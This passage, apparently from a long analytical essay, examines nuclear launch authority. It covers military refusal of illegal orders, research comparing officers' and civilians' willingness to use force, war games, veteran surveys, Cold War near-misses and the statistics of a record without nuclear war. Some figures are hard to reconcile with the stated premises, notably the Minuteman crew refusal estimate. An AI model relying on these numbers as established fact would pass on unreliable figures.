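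Four days later General John Hyten, who then held the post, told a conference in Halifax, Canada, how he would respond to an illegal launch order. According to *Head of US nuke operations would push back on illegal launch order* (Insinna, 2017), he would tell the president that the order was illegal, the president would ask what would be legal, and the two would work out other options. "We're not stupid people," he said. "We think about these things a lot."

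Hyten described something closer to a negotiation than a refusal, and it would end with the president choosing a different strike. It depends on the president speaking to the head of Strategic Command and asking what would be legal. A president could also dismiss a general who objected and turn to the next one, though in an attack that left six minutes to decide, there would hardly be time to negotiate or to replace anyone.

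Kehler's answer is more candid. A general who objected might cause enough delay and confusion for others to intervene, and a president who met open resistance from the head of the nuclear forces might well back down. But this would depend on the people involved that day. Hyten and Kehler were also talking about themselves, so their promise is little evidence of whether the duty officer in the war room, who could send the order without them, would hold it back.

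### The video and the argument since

On 18 November 2025 Senators Mark Kelly and Elissa Slotkin and four members of the House, all Democrats who had served in the military or intelligence agencies, posted a video telling people still serving that they could refuse illegal orders. They named no specific order and did not mention nuclear weapons.

Trump called the video seditious behaviour, punishable by death. The Pentagon announced an investigation of Kelly, a retired Navy captain, because retired officers remain subject to military law. In January 2026 Defense Secretary Pete Hegseth censured him and moved to reduce his retirement rank. The next month a grand jury declined to indict the lawmakers, and a federal judge blocked the Pentagon's action against Kelly.

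The six stated the law correctly but did not explain that the duty to refuse covers only obviously illegal orders, so a young officer could have thought it covered any order that seemed wrong. The government's response could do more harm, because an officer who has seen a senator investigated for repeating the rule has another reason not to be the first to refuse an illegal order.

Military lawyers and scholars were still arguing about this in the autumn of 2026. Several argue that officers should not be the check on a president. Rasmussen and Kwan (2026), in *Who Checks the President?*, assign that job to elected officials, constitutional institutions and the American people. H.R. McMaster, a retired general who was Trump's national security adviser when Hyten spoke, argues in Freedom Frequency's *Washington's Bright Line* that the public trusts the armed forces because it expects them to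 be nonpartisan. An officer who overrules a president is likely to look partisan, at least to the president's supporters.

Shulkitas gives the fullest reasons for officers not to refuse orders too readily. He thinks an army that obeys anything is dangerous, but that "a force swift to refuse is a catastrophe waiting for an opportunity." He argues that civilian control means accepting that elected civilians can make serious decisions an officer thinks wrong, and that an individual officer usually sees only part of the situation. He also quotes Risa Brooks, Jim Golby and Heidi Urben, scholars of civil-military relations who fear an officer corps that picks and chooses among lawful orders.

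Shulkitas also cites writers who worry about the opposite failure. Rachel VanLandingham, a military law scholar, warns that Congress has neglected its power over war and left the military as "a firewall made of parchment" against an unconstitutional war. Carrie Lee, another specialist, finds that officers cannot rely on professional duty for guidance when orders that damage democracy may still be lawful. For such cases, Shulkitas proposes what he calls deliberative friction, in which an officer with a credible constitutional concern would put it in writing to the commander, copy an inspector general, and leave the decision to the commander.

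The Cold War record supports a stronger argument than the ones these critics make. A right to overrule the president would belong to aggressive officers as well as cautious ones. LeMay thought he understood the Soviet threat better than the White House did, and Grechko was sure enough of his own judgement to break a standing order and shoot down a plane. If the armed forces had accepted in 1962 that a commander could set aside a presidential decision he thought disastrous, the Joint Chiefs could have set aside the president's decision to blockade Cuba. A right only to refuse a launch would be safer, since a general cannot start a war by refusing to fire. But an officer used to deciding which orders to obey might not keep to that limit.

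The critics' alternatives also work slowly. Elections, courts and Congress can correct a president over months, and a memo to an inspector general may matter years later. None of them can act in the few minutes between a president's decision and a launch. Deliberative friction could help earlier, when planners draw up the options and lawyers review them. Unless the law changes to require a second person's consent, only military personnel could stop a launch once the president has ordered it.

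## Do soldiers and civilians differ in systematic comparisons?

Individual episodes can support either side, with LeMay as a reason to distrust senior commanders and Ridgway as a reason to trust them. Political scientists have tried to avoid this problem by comparing many officers, leaders or governments, though nearly all their data concern conventional force.

### Caution and bias

The American political scientist Samuel Huntington made the classic case for military caution in *The Soldier and the State* (1957). He argued that professional officers judge other countries by what their forces can do rather than by what their governments intend, so officers see many threats and want more weapons, but not more wars. *How Prior Military Experience Influences The Future Militarized Behavior Of Leaders* (Horowitz and Stam, 2012) quotes his line "The military man rarely favors war" alongside similar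 views from the sociologist Morris Janowitz. Soldiers die in wars, a defeat can end a commander's career, and officers often think that civilians underestimate the losses war brings.

Huntington's examples included the German generals who tried to slow Hitler down, some of whom Hitler replaced. He also thought that German generals before the First World War had treated war as a last resort. That claim is harder to defend, because Helmuth von Moltke, the chief of the general staff, told the Kaiser in December 1912 that war was unavoidable and the sooner it came the better.

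Scott Sagan argued in *The Spread of Nuclear Weapons* (1995), his book-length debate with the political scientist Kenneth Waltz, that military organisations are prone to reasoning like Moltke's. He thought they lean towards offensive plans and preventive war, which means attacking a rival before it grows stronger. People who expect war are more likely to join the armed forces, and their training strengthens the expectation. An officer who thinks war is inevitable may conclude that fighting now is better than fighting later. Attacking first also lets a military follow its own plan instead of reacting to the enemy's, and officers tend to regard the aftermath as the politicians' job. Sagan cited the American officers who favoured preventive war against the Soviet Union in the early 1950s, before Eisenhower ruled it out. He feared that in new nuclear states under military rule, nobody would overrule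 such officers.

Waltz answered that soldiers may well be more cautious than civilians. He reasoned that generals dislike fighting even conventional wars in unfamiliar conditions, and nobody knows what a nuclear battlefield would look like. He also thought that fear of retaliation would restrain whoever was in charge, soldier or civilian.

Some of what Sagan describes is compatible with caution. Armed forces compete for money, so they have reason to exaggerate threats and the usefulness of force. But a military can want a larger budget without wanting a war, which might destroy the forces it bought. It is harder to tell whether officers hold back because of their profession or because civilians can punish them for a disaster.

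### Starting wars and escalating them

Richard Betts studied the advice that American presidents received from officers and civilians in *Soldiers, Statesmen, and Cold War Crises* (1977). Horowitz and Stam reanalysed his table of cases from the early Cold War and found that high-level officers were no more supportive than civilians of sending forces abroad or going to war, but more supportive of escalation once a war had begun. The comparison leaves out field commanders, presumably including MacArthur in Korea. That is a large omission for the nuclear question, since Eisenhower gave some of his advance permissions to commanders overseas.

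Christopher Gelpi and Peter Feaver (2002) found a similar split over a much longer period. *Speak softly and carry a big stick?* compared the share of veterans in the American political elite with the country's use of force in international disputes from 1816 to 1992. When more members of Congress and the Cabinet were veterans, the United States was less likely to start using force, but when it did, it was more likely to escalate to a high level. Feaver and Gelpi (2013), in *Hagel and the Veteran Effect*, call both effects substantial, even after accounting for the usual predictors of conflict.

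They also surveyed rising mid-ranking officers, elite civilians, and the general public. Civilians who had never served were five times as likely as the officers to call humanitarian missions a "very important" use of the armed forces. They were also much more likely to want limits on force to reduce the risk of escalation, while officers and elite veterans preferred to use force decisively. Veterans' answers generally fell between those of the two groups, but closer to the officers'.

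These preferences are consistent if officers and civilians see force as serving different purposes. A politician may see a small strike, a blockade or an alert as a message to an opponent that can be adjusted or withdrawn. An officer is more likely to see force as a way to defeat an enemy, and to think that a limited operation risks soldiers' lives without achieving much. Someone who thinks this way will be reluctant to go to war, but will want enough troops and firepower to win if war comes. Feaver and Gelpi connect this with the Powell Doctrine, named after General Colin Powell, which holds that the United States should use force rarely but decisively.

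In conventional wars, that combination might save lives. Between nuclear powers it could be dangerous, because a country is most likely to consider nuclear weapons during a conflict, when officers have tended to want more force. Kennedy's blockade in 1962 was the sort of limited measure that officers in the survey disliked, and it gave Khrushchev time to back down. But the escalation in the American data was conventional, and an officer who wants decisive force might ask for more divisions without ever considering a nuclear weapon.

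Military and civilian preferences are also hard to separate, because civilians often adopt what officers want. According to *Principals with Agency*, President Barack Obama was committed to reducing the role of nuclear weapons and his administration heard many arguments from outside the armed forces, but the policy ended up close to what the military favoured. Opposing officers in public hurts a politician's standing, while siding with them offers protection from criticism. A civilian adviser who recommends force may therefore be repeating a general's view, in which case comparing their recommendations would make the two groups look more alike than they are.

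### When officers govern

The American findings come from a country with strong civilian control. Sechser (2004), in *Are Soldiers Less War-Prone than Statesmen?*, compared countries under military rule with countries under civilian control. He presents the study as the first quantitative test of whether officers are more cautious than civilians about using force. He found that military-ruled states were significantly more likely to start militarized conflicts. He argues that officers in a country like the United States are cautious partly because civilian leaders can punish them for a failed military operation, and that without this oversight they have stronger incentives to promote force.

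This matters for proposals to give officers more say over nuclear launches, because officers may be cautious only when they are not in charge. But generals who seize power are probably bolder than the average general, so their record may exaggerate how aggressive officers would be without civilian control. Countries with hostile neighbours may also be more likely both to fall under military rule and to get into armed conflicts. *The Initiation of Interstate Armed Conflicts and Military Rule*, which covers conflicts from 1946 to 2007, supports this last point, since it finds that military rulers started conflicts where a territorial dispute already existed.

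The same research found that military dictators who ruled alone started wars and armed conflicts more often than juntas, in which several officers govern together. Officers seem to restrain each other somewhat when they have to agree. But shared rule does not always prevent reckless decisions. Argentina's junta invaded the Falkland Islands in 1982, less than four months after Leopoldo Galtieri took over its leadership.

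*How Civilian Control May Breed the Use of Force* describes how civilian control might instead encourage military action by making it look legitimate. This requires several conditions at once, including an already militaristic political culture and an external trigger.

### Leaders who have been soldiers

Horowitz and Stam coded what more than 2,500 heads of state who held power between 1875 and 2004 had done before taking office, including whether each had served in the armed forces, faced the risk of death in a combat zone, or taken part in a rebellion. They then used dispute records through 2001 to check whether each leader started a militarized dispute in a given year. Their main model covers 2,124 leaders and 10,683 observations, most of which represent one leader in one year.

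In the raw figures, leaders with no military service started disputes in 14 per cent of the observations, compared with about 22 per cent for combat veterans and 24 per cent for those who had served but not seen combat. Powerful and threatened countries get into more disputes whoever leads them, so Horowitz and Stam adjusted for national power, the leader's age, the type of government and whether other states had challenged the country in the previous five years. The table gives their adjusted estimates.

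| Leader's background | Estimated chance of starting a dispute in a year |
|---|---|
| No military service | 12% |
| Military service with combat | 13% |
| Rebel | 17% |
| Military service without combat | 18% |
| Rebel, and military service without combat | 24% |

By their calculation, military service without combat raises the chance of a dispute by 55 per cent compared with no service, and nearly doubles the odds of starting a war. Combat veterans were about as likely to start disputes as leaders who had never served, so the table does not quite support the usual summary that combat makes leaders cautious. The more notable result is that leaders who had served but not fought, such as Kaiser Wilhelm II and George W. Bush, were readier to start disputes than either group.

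In highly autocratic states, combat experience was associated with an increase about nine percentage points larger than elsewhere, and under military regimes the gap was about twelve points. Horowitz and Stam think this is partly because coups reward officers who are comfortable with violence, while elections tend to screen them out. They point out that Eisenhower became president and the more aggressive MacArthur and LeMay did not. LeMay ran for vice-president in 1968 and lost.

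The Cuban missile crisis closely fits Horowitz and Stam's findings. Khrushchev wrote to Kennedy on 26 October 1962 that he had taken part in two wars and knew that war ends when it "has rolled through cities and villages". Kennedy had commanded a patrol boat in the Pacific during the Second World War. Castro, who asked Khrushchev for a nuclear first strike if the Americans invaded, is one of the former rebels whom Horowitz and Stam name as typical of their results. But three leaders in one crisis can only illustrate a pattern, and all three had other reasons for what they did.

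Most missile launch officers resemble the leaders who served without fighting, since they work in an underground capsule. The data describe people who went on to run countries, so they don't show that launch officers are unusually aggressive. But they weaken the argument that launch crews must be cautious because soldiers know what war is like.

Researchers still have not settled the question. *Military Experience and Casualty Sensitivity in Elite Discourse* (2025) calls the effect of military experience on political elites a central puzzle.

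### Playing at nuclear war

With hardly any real cases to study, researchers have turned to war games, in which people play governments or commanders in an invented crisis. The RAND Corporation ran some of the first in the 1950s. According to *Moral Choices Without Moral Language* (2021), its mathematicians were quick to launch nuclear weapons in their games, while its social scientists showed restraint. The two divisions had also designed their games differently, so the rules may have affected the results as much as the players did. The difference was between two groups of RAND researchers, not between soldiers and civilians.

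*Would U.S. Leaders Push the Button?* (Pauly 2018) uses the declassified records of 26 American war games held between 1958 and 1972. Unlike most experiments, these games involved senior officials and officers, some of whom later faced similar decisions in reality. During the missile crisis, the Pentagon official John McNaughton remarked on "how realistic Schelling's games are", referring to exercises the economist Thomas Schelling had designed a few months earlier.

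Pauly looked through the records of these games for the reasons players decided against nuclear attacks. Ludvik (2019), in *Article Review 120*, reports that fear of retaliation or escalation came up in 12 games, doubts about the usefulness of nuclear weapons in nine, and worries about reputation in eight. Ethical objections appeared in only three, and the danger of setting a precedent in one. If these records are a fair guide, officials held back because they expected a nuclear attack to go badly for them, and few argued that it would be wrong.

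Pauly's counts are by game, so they do not show whether officers argued differently from civilians. The two groups seem to have agreed in at least one game, EPSILON, held in 1972. A participant reported afterwards that no team member, "military and civilian alike", had seen any real role for nuclear weapons, and that nobody would promise that using them would not lead to further escalation. The designers of another game, DETEX, tried to make small nuclear weapons look attractive and low-risk, but the American players still could not see how using them would deter another attack.

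Ludvik thinks about a quarter of Pauly's classifications of the players' reasons are debatable. He also objects that the published descriptions of the scenarios are not detailed enough. A game about a crisis in Poland, for example, might have resembled the Soviet invasions of Hungary and Czechoslovakia, when the United States had no obvious reason to consider nuclear weapons. Refusing to use them in such a game would be very weak evidence of the players' caution.

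Still, Ludvik accepts Pauly's finding that the officials were much more cautious than undergraduates who played similar games at Stanford in the 1960s. This is the study's most useful comparison because it suggests that experience with the subject encourages restraint.

More recent official games are a poor way to compare soldiers with civilians. According to Anderson's *The Value of Nuclear Crisis Simulations* (2022), senior civilians seldom take part in the Pentagon's games, and a colonel or someone more junior often plays the senior civilian leaders. If the "president" in such a game shows restraint, that may reflect a colonel's idea of how a president behaves.

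The Center for Strategic and International Studies, a Washington research institute, worked with the Massachusetts Institute of Technology on 15 games about a Chinese invasion of Taiwan. Players acted as operational commanders who could recommend nuclear use, a role close to that of a senior commander advising a president. The project's report, which The Republic of Agora (2024) reposted, examines what creates pressure to use nuclear weapons and what happens afterwards, but it does not estimate how likely nuclear use would be.

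### Asking people directly

Surveys can reach many more people than war games, but most have polled the general public. Sagan and Benjamin Valentino found in 2017 that more than half of Americans would prefer a nuclear strike on an Iranian city to a costly ground invasion. According to *When Our Minds Go Nuclear* (2026), even people who oppose nuclear weapons become more willing to accept their use as expected American troop deaths rise. The Joint Chiefs made a similar exception in Korea.

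Officers seem less willing than the public to support nuclear use. Logan (2025), in *Elite–Public Gaps on Nuclear Weapons*, ran parallel experiments on the American public, before and after the war in Ukraine began, and on a group of American officers and strategists. The officers and strategists were significantly more reluctant. But members of the public who knew a lot about nuclear weapons, or considered them an important issue, answered more like the officers. This suggests that knowledge causes the difference, and politicians can acquire knowledge too.

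*Elite-public gaps in support for nuclear and chemical strikes*, by Smetana, Vranka and Rosendorf, also found substantial gaps between British members of parliament and British citizens. So officers in one country and politicians in another differ from the people around them, but neither comparison includes both officers and politicians.

Two similar experiments allow a closer comparison of how far officers and politicians follow public opinion on conventional force. Erik Lin-Greenberg found that American officers' support for an operation in Somalia was 15 percentage points higher when they learned that the public favoured it than when they learned that the public opposed it. Michael Tomz, Jessica Weeks and Keren Yarhi-Milo found a 16-point difference among Israeli members of parliament considering strikes on Lebanon. The scenarios differed, so the match may be a coincidence, but it gives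 no reason to think that public opinion influences officers less than politicians.

In the summer of 2024, the Human Security Lab at the University of Massachusetts Amherst surveyed 750 veterans and serving personnel and 750 members of the general public about nuclear orders. The university reported that the two groups gave almost identical answers. In both groups, 83 per cent said a nuclear strike on a populated civilian area should never be legal, and 55 per cent of the military group and 56 per cent of the public wanted stricter conditions for any launch. The military group was more likely to mention the risk of retaliation against Americans, while the public worried more about starvation, fire and radiation.

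Between 9 and 23 June 2025, while Israel and then the United States were bombing Iran's nuclear facilities, the lab asked another 750 veterans and serving personnel what they would do if ordered to take part in the nuclear bombing of a civilian city. UMass Amherst's *As Iran Crisis Unfolded, Military-Trained Americans’ Support of President’s Sole Authority* reports that 44 per cent said they would comply, 42 per cent said they would refuse, and 14 per cent gave another answer. Many in this last group said they would ask for more information or protest to their superiors. Only 32 per cent wanted the president to keep sole authority over nuclear weapons, and support for it fell by ten points during the two weeks.

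The survey has a margin of error of 4.3 points, so it cannot show whether more people would comply or refuse. But if this sample and the previous year's held similar views, the gap between the two results implies that at least a quarter of the people in them would help carry out an attack they thought should be illegal.

If each launch officer in a Minuteman squadron independently had a 42 per cent chance of refusing, only about 34 per cent of crews would cast a launch vote, and the chance of a launch would be about 55 per cent.

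Real launch officers would almost certainly refuse less often than survey respondents. In the 2024 military sample, 47 per cent of respondents were 65 or older and only 8 per cent were under 30 (Human Security Lab, *Military v. Civilian Attitudes Toward Nuclear Use and Legality*, 2024). Most were probably veterans who had never worked with nuclear weapons, and the 2025 sample was probably similar. The Air Force, by contrast, screens its launch officers for willingness to fire. Refusing in a survey also has no consequences, whereas a launch officer would have only a few minutes to decide, with a partner waiting.

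The lab's question also told people that the target was a civilian city. A Minuteman crew would see only a target number.

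## What can a record without nuclear war prove?

Every crisis and false alarm since 1945 has ended without a nuclear attack, so anyone who credits officers or leaders with that result has to argue about what would have happened otherwise. Two reviews of these episodes reached almost opposite conclusions.

### Close or very distant

In the Chatham House report *Too Close for Comfort*, Lewis, Williams and colleagues (2014) described 13 cases in which they believe a state came near to using nuclear weapons through misjudgement or misperception. Three come from October 1962, and the latest is the stand-off between India and Pakistan over Kashmir in 2001 and 2002. They concluded that the world had been lucky, and that individual decisions, often against protocol, had several times "saved the day".

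Tertrais (2017), in *“On the brink”—really?*, reviewed 37 alleged close calls and rejected luck as the explanation for the absence of nuclear war. He found that the people in charge of nuclear weapons had, with rare exceptions, been "responsible, prudent, and careful", and rated the incidents from "not-so-close" to "very distant". The historian Francis Gavin (2020) similarly writes in *How Dangerous?* that there has arguably been no real threat of thermonuclear war since the Cuban missile crisis.

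The two sides mostly agree on what happened but disagree about what would have happened next. People who doubt that the officers above Petrov would have rejected five confirmed launches think his alarm came close to causing nuclear war, while people who trust those officers do not. Those officers never had to judge a false alarm that the satellite centre had confirmed, so the episode is poor evidence about what they would have done. *A Model For The Probability Of Nuclear War* (Baum, de Neufville and Barrett, 2018) lists 60 incidents but does not score how close any of them came to nuclear war, citing these two reviews as evidence that experts disagree.

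Part of the disagreement is about consequences rather than probability. Lewis and colleagues define risk as probability multiplied by consequences, so an unlikely nuclear war can still be a high risk. They also admit that nobody will ever know exactly how close the world came to one. Even if Tertrais is right that most incidents were several steps from a launch, Lewis and colleagues could still be right that several steps were too few.

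Their claim about protocol is harder to defend. It is unclear whether Petrov broke his instructions, and Arkhipov talked to a captain of his own rank. Their list omits the duty officer who did depart from procedure in October 1979 by not making a NUCFLASH call.

The choice of cases also affects who looks cautious. Lewis and colleagues left out the Berlin crisis of 1961 because they thought deliberate manoeuvring by both sides, rather than misperception, had driven it. A list of mistakes will feature the people who catch them, and most of those people rank below political leaders. The people Lewis and colleagues praise for good judgement include an American pilot who found his way out of Soviet airspace, a British intelligence officer who recognised a false warning of attack, and Petrov.

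Bennett's *Historical Case Study* covers a different set of cases, 12 situations in which senior leaders considered using nuclear weapons on purpose. In these cases, political leaders often restrained others. During the 1973 Middle East war, for example, the Israeli prime minister, Golda Meir, refused to let her defence minister, Moshe Dayan, prepare a nuclear demonstration blast. Someone who read only Bennett's cases might conclude that leaders are a safer check than the people below them, the opposite of what they might conclude from the Chatham House cases alone.

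Even a fair list would be hard to sort into soldiers and civilians. Bennett suggests that military leaders have been more willing than civilians to use nuclear weapons, and cites the 1948 Berlin crisis as an example. But in his own list, Defense Secretary James Forrestal, a civilian, recommended a strike in 1948.

### Luck

Dean Acheson, a former secretary of state who advised Kennedy during the Cuban missile crisis, credited "plain dumb luck" for its outcome, according to Nautilus. Acheson had wanted to bomb the missile sites, but Kennedy chose a blockade. Acheson therefore had a reason to credit luck rather than Kennedy's judgment, though he may still have been right.

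The political scientist Benoît Pelopidas, one of the Chatham House team, has made the most sustained academic case for taking luck seriously. In *The unbearable lightness of luck* (2017), he argues that overconfidence in people's ability to control nuclear weapons is itself dangerous. Leaders who think earlier leaders managed crises skilfully may be more willing to risk another. On this view, an outcome is lucky if it depended on something nobody controlled. The B-59 incident fits this definition well, since a signalman stuck on a ladder may have kept Arkhipov on the conning tower long enough to read the American apology.

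But chance had also helped to create that danger, when an aircraft's flash devices looked like gunfire. Counting only the good luck makes the escape look more miraculous than it was. Events can also be outside anyone's control and still be unlikely to end in war. If the chance of disaster on B-59 was one in a hundred, the crew needed no special luck to survive, even though nobody planned the signalman's accident.

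Hellman's *Probabilistic Risk Assessment* collects very different estimates of the risk from people who took part in the missile crisis. Kennedy put the chance of war between one in three and even, according to his speechwriter, Theodore Sorensen. McGeorge Bundy thought the chance of a nuclear exchange was one in a hundred, and Treasury Secretary Douglas Dillon recalled that "we didn't think there was any real risk". All three belonged to the same group and had access to much the same information, and none of them knew that Soviet nuclear warheads were in Cuba.

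### Organisations that hide their failures

Scott Sagan's *The Limits of Safety* (1993) studies accidents and near-accidents in the American nuclear forces. Sagan drew on the sociologist Charles Perrow, who argued that some accidents are "normal" in systems whose parts interact in complicated ways and that leave little time to intervene. In such systems, small failures combine in ways nobody foresaw, and an extra safety device can create a new way to fail. The false alarms of June 1980 are an example, because the faulty numbers travelled in messages that NORAD sent to test its lines.

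Sagan also argued that organisations learn less from such events than they should, because they have reasons to hide them or blame someone junior. He wrote elsewhere that the Pentagon would not warn new nuclear states about the limits of safety, because doing so would mean admitting "to others, and itself, how dangerous our own nuclear history has been". Lewis and colleagues similarly argue that an organisation has less reason to look for defects in the system when it treats an error as one person's fault. The Soviet investigators' reprimand of Petrov over his logbook is an example of such blame, although a commission also found the fault in the satellite software.

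There are good reasons to think that the most serious incidents are publicly known. The American armed forces failed to keep the false alarms of 1979 and 1980 secret, and the Senate investigated them within months. Podvig writes that the Soviet record consists mostly of memoirs, interviews and semi-official histories, with almost no documents, but he is still fairly confident that the most serious Soviet incidents have come to light. He does not know whether Soviet forces learned from them, because nobody has published a systematic account of what went wrong.

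Bennett notes that most known close calls are American because the United States has declassified the most. There is much less evidence about Britain, France, China, India, Pakistan, Israel and North Korea, so conclusions about officers apply mostly to American and Soviet ones.

### What thirteen successes allow

Suppose that every near-miss has the same chance, *p*, of ending in nuclear use, and that one case does not affect the next. The chance of getting through *n* cases safely is then (1 − *p*) multiplied by itself *n* times, or (1 − *p*)^*n*. A common statistical rule, called 95 per cent confidence, is to keep any value of *p* that would produce a record this good at least 5 per cent of the time. Setting (1 − *p*)^*n* equal to 0.05 and solving for *p* gives the highest value that survives:

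*p* = 1 − 0.05^(1/*n*)

For the 13 Chatham House cases, 0.05^(1/13) is about 0.79, so *p* is about 21 per cent. If each near-miss had a one in five chance of ending in nuclear use, there would still be about a one in twenty chance that all 13 ended safely. The 13 cases alone cannot rule out a rate of 20 per cent, though the true rate may be far lower, and a rate of one in a million would fit the record even better.

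| Cases, all without a failure | Highest failure rate the record allows |
|---|---|
| 3 | 63% |
| 10 | 26% |
| 13 | 21% |
| 37 | 8% |
| 299 | 1% |

Dividing the cases between officers and leaders makes the problem worse. If officers and crews had stopped ten of the 13 and leaders had stopped three, the record would be consistent with failure rates of up to 26 per cent for officers and crews and up to 63 per cent for leaders. This split is hypothetical, because many real cases involved both groups.

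A record without nuclear war cannot show whether officers or political leaders are more cautious. If officers failed in 20 per cent of cases and leaders in 1 per cent, all 13 cases would end safely about 10 per cent of the time. With the rates swapped, the figure would be about 46 per cent. This is slight evidence that officers are more cautious, but only because they had more cases in which to fail, and neither pair of rates is unlikely enough to dismiss.

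The number of cases is uncertain. Bennett says there are 13 well-documented contexts of accidental or unauthorised close calls, but his list has 14 entries. It omits Petrov's alarm, and its entry for the Cuban missile crisis covers 12 separate incidents. If 50 more near-misses had ended safely in secret, the total of 63 would lower the highest allowable rate to about 5 per cent. Near-misses would then have been more common than people think, but each would have been less dangerous.

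### Counting years, tyres and officers

Hellman counts years instead of cases. He compares each of the 66 years from 1955, when he dates the start of nuclear deterrence, to 2021 with a coin toss in which tails means no nuclear war. Every toss has come up tails. If the chance of war were 1 per cent a year, the chance of 66 years without one would be about 52 per cent. It would be 13 per cent if the yearly chance were 3 per cent, and about one in a thousand if it were 10 per cent, so the record does rule out very high risks.

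A clean record cannot realistically confirm that a risk is very low. According to Lewis and colleagues, an American army study in 1955 set the acceptable chance of a hydrogen bomb accidentally exploding in the United States at 1 in 100,000 per year. Showing from a clean record alone that the risk was that low, at 95 per cent confidence, would take about 300,000 years without such an explosion. According to Podvig, Soviet designers wanted an unauthorised launch to be about as unlikely as a catastrophic asteroid impact. They had to rely on engineering analysis because they could never have waited long enough to test this.

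Hellman tries to learn more from the record by looking for times when nuclear war came close. His analogy is the Concorde, a supersonic airliner that had no fatal crashes until July 2000, when a burst tyre led to a ruptured fuel tank, a fire and a crash. Its tyres had been failing at least ten times as often as those of slower airliners, and more than 10 per cent of those failures had punctured a fuel tank. Engineers could have seen the danger from these partial failures before the crash.

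The method is sound, but near-misses are much harder to measure than punctured tanks. Hellman suggests a chance of around 25 per cent that B-59 would have used its torpedo, since one of the two officers involved wanted to. He reasons similarly about the 1999 airport crisis at Pristina in Kosovo, where a British general refused an American superior's order that he feared would lead to combat with Russian troops, telling him, "Sir, I'm not starting World War III for you." Since one of the two generals thought the risk worth taking, Hellman starts from an estimate of 50 per cent.

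Two officers who disagree are not a random sample of officers, and we can't assume that each was equally likely to win the argument. Bennett raises this problem about B-59. If Arkhipov was the only one of three officers to object, his odds of prevailing might have been one in three, or he might usually have won such arguments. Radchenko, looking at the same testimony, thinks the chance of nuclear war was exceedingly small.

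Hellman estimates that the overall risk of nuclear war is on the order of 1 per cent a year. He thinks 0.1 per cent would be too low, because with one major crisis every 66 years there would be about 15 in a thousand years, and at least one of those would probably end in nuclear war. With Kennedy's odds for the 1962 crisis, one such crisis every 66 years gives a risk of 0.5 to 0.8 per cent a year, fairly close to Hellman's figure. With Bundy's odds of one in a hundred, the risk is about 0.015 per cent a year. The political scientist Katzenstein (2025), in *The Missiles of 1962*, cites the forecaster Nate Silver's estimate of 0.35 per cent a year. These annual figures depend heavily on how close the 1962 crisis came to nuclear war, so they can't settle that dispute.

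### The missing failures

A general nuclear war might have left nobody to record it, so any surviving history of near-misses would probably show that none ended in one, whether the odds had been good or terrible. A clean record is therefore weaker evidence about the risk of total catastrophe than the formula suggests. It is better evidence about smaller disasters, such as the use of a single nuclear torpedo or an accidental launch in peacetime, because historians would probably have survived them and known about them.

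Officers' lesser failures appear in the record because the world survived them. They include Grechko's decision to shoot down the U-2, the attack on Flight 007 and the response to a mistaken alert order in the mid-1970s, which one Soviet command centre out of about 30 obeyed. With one failure in 30, the highest failure rate that passes the 5 per cent test is about 15 per cent, lower than the 21 per cent from the 13 famous near-misses. That is a limit on how often command centres obey a mistaken order, not on how often officers start wars, but it is at least based on what the officers did, whereas in the famous cases someone else could still have prevented a war after a warning officer made the wrong choice.

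The surviving witnesses are not a fair sample either. Lewis and colleagues point out that people responsible for errors are unlikely to talk about them. An officer who doubted a false alarm may eventually receive prizes and give interviews, while one who believed it has good reason to keep quiet. The evidence can also favor political leaders. Kennedy's secret tape of the Joint Chiefs is unusually good evidence of his restraint, but he knew the recorder was running.

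Officers on duty also face far more alarms than leaders do. The formula gives a failure rate below one in a thousand for Hart and Goldwater's 3,703 routine conferences, but most of those cases were easy, so the rate doesn't show that American warning officers are almost infallible.

An alarm reaches a president only if the officers below have not dismissed it, so leaders should see fewer but more convincing alarms. Leaders could therefore have a worse record than officers without being less cautious, just as a heart surgeon may lose more patients than an equally skilled family doctor because the surgeon gets the harder cases. Leaders can also create the crises they have to survive. Khrushchev deserves credit for withdrawing the missiles from Cuba, but he had also put them there, which no warning officer could have done.

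### Several checks in a row

People who think the near-misses did not come close to nuclear war usually point to the checks that remained. Suppose three officers in a chain must each believe a false alarm before it reaches the leadership, and each would believe one false alarm in ten. If their errors are independent, meaning that one officer's mistake doesn't change the chance of another's, the chance that all three are wrong is 0.1 × 0.1 × 0.1, or one in a thousand.

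Now suppose that nine alarms in ten come in calm times, when each officer wrongly believes only 5 per cent of them. The tenth comes during a crisis, when each officer wrongly believes 55 per cent. Each officer is still wrong about one alarm in ten on average. But all three are now wrong about 17 times in a thousand, and almost all of those errors come in the crisis. The same three checks are 17 times less safe because their mistakes tend to happen together. (This is also why the odds for a Minuteman squadron change so much if its crews doubt the same orders.)

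Satellites and radars are fairly independent of each other, because sunlight on clouds can fool an infrared sensor but not a radar. Officers are less independent, because one who hears that the previous officer confirmed an alarm will find it easier to believe. Podvig argues that Soviet officers were able to dismiss false alarms partly because they all expected a nuclear war to come only after a long crisis and knew that their equipment was unreliable. A crisis would have removed the first reason for every officer at once. Bennett adds that in a crisis, forces go on higher alert with fewer safeguards, and people have less time to decide.

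A false alarm in October 1962 shows how this can happen. *Nuclear close calls*, a Wikipedia article that draws on Sagan's research, describes how a faulty alarm at Volk Field in Wisconsin signaled nuclear-armed fighters to take off. The pilots had heard there would be no practice alerts, so they believed war was starting. The base commander contacted the base at Duluth, where the alert had begun after a bear was mistaken for an intruder, and learned it was a false alarm. An officer then drove a car onto the runway with its lights flashing to stop the planes. The pilots had all trusted the same alarm, and the commander caught the error by asking people who had other information.

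## Where should the human check sit?

The commander at Volk Field could stop the fighters because he had a telephone, a few minutes and the authority to call them back. Anyone expected to catch a mistaken nuclear order needs similar means of communication, time and authority, but a person who can stop a mistaken order can usually stop a valid one too.

Peter Feaver (2017), in *On the Authority to Order the Use of Nuclear Weapons*, described this to the Senate Foreign Relations Committee as the always/never problem. An adversary who thinks a first strike would leave the United States unable to retaliate has a reason to strike early in a crisis. A safeguard that might leave the arsenal unusable could therefore help cause a war, but a single unauthorized explosion could also start one. Feaver thinks the right balance changes with the threats and the technology, so the problem has no permanent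 solution.

He sorts the safeguards into hardware (such as locks on weapons), software (rules and procedures) and "wetware" (people). He thinks the people matter most, partly because they can defeat the other two. When superiors tighten control so far that subordinates fear they can't do their jobs, the subordinates find ways around it, and their superiors may never find out. Admiral Felt's reported decision to pass launch authority down to his officers looks like an example.

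### Crews and warning officers

If a Minuteman squadron needed four launch votes instead of two, two reluctant crews out of five could block a launch, where today it takes four. But the squadron would be less able to launch after an attack. If each launch centre had an even chance of surviving, there would be an 81 per cent chance that at least two of the five survived, but only a 19 per cent chance that at least four did. An enemy could disarm the squadron by destroying two launch centres, without hitting any silos.

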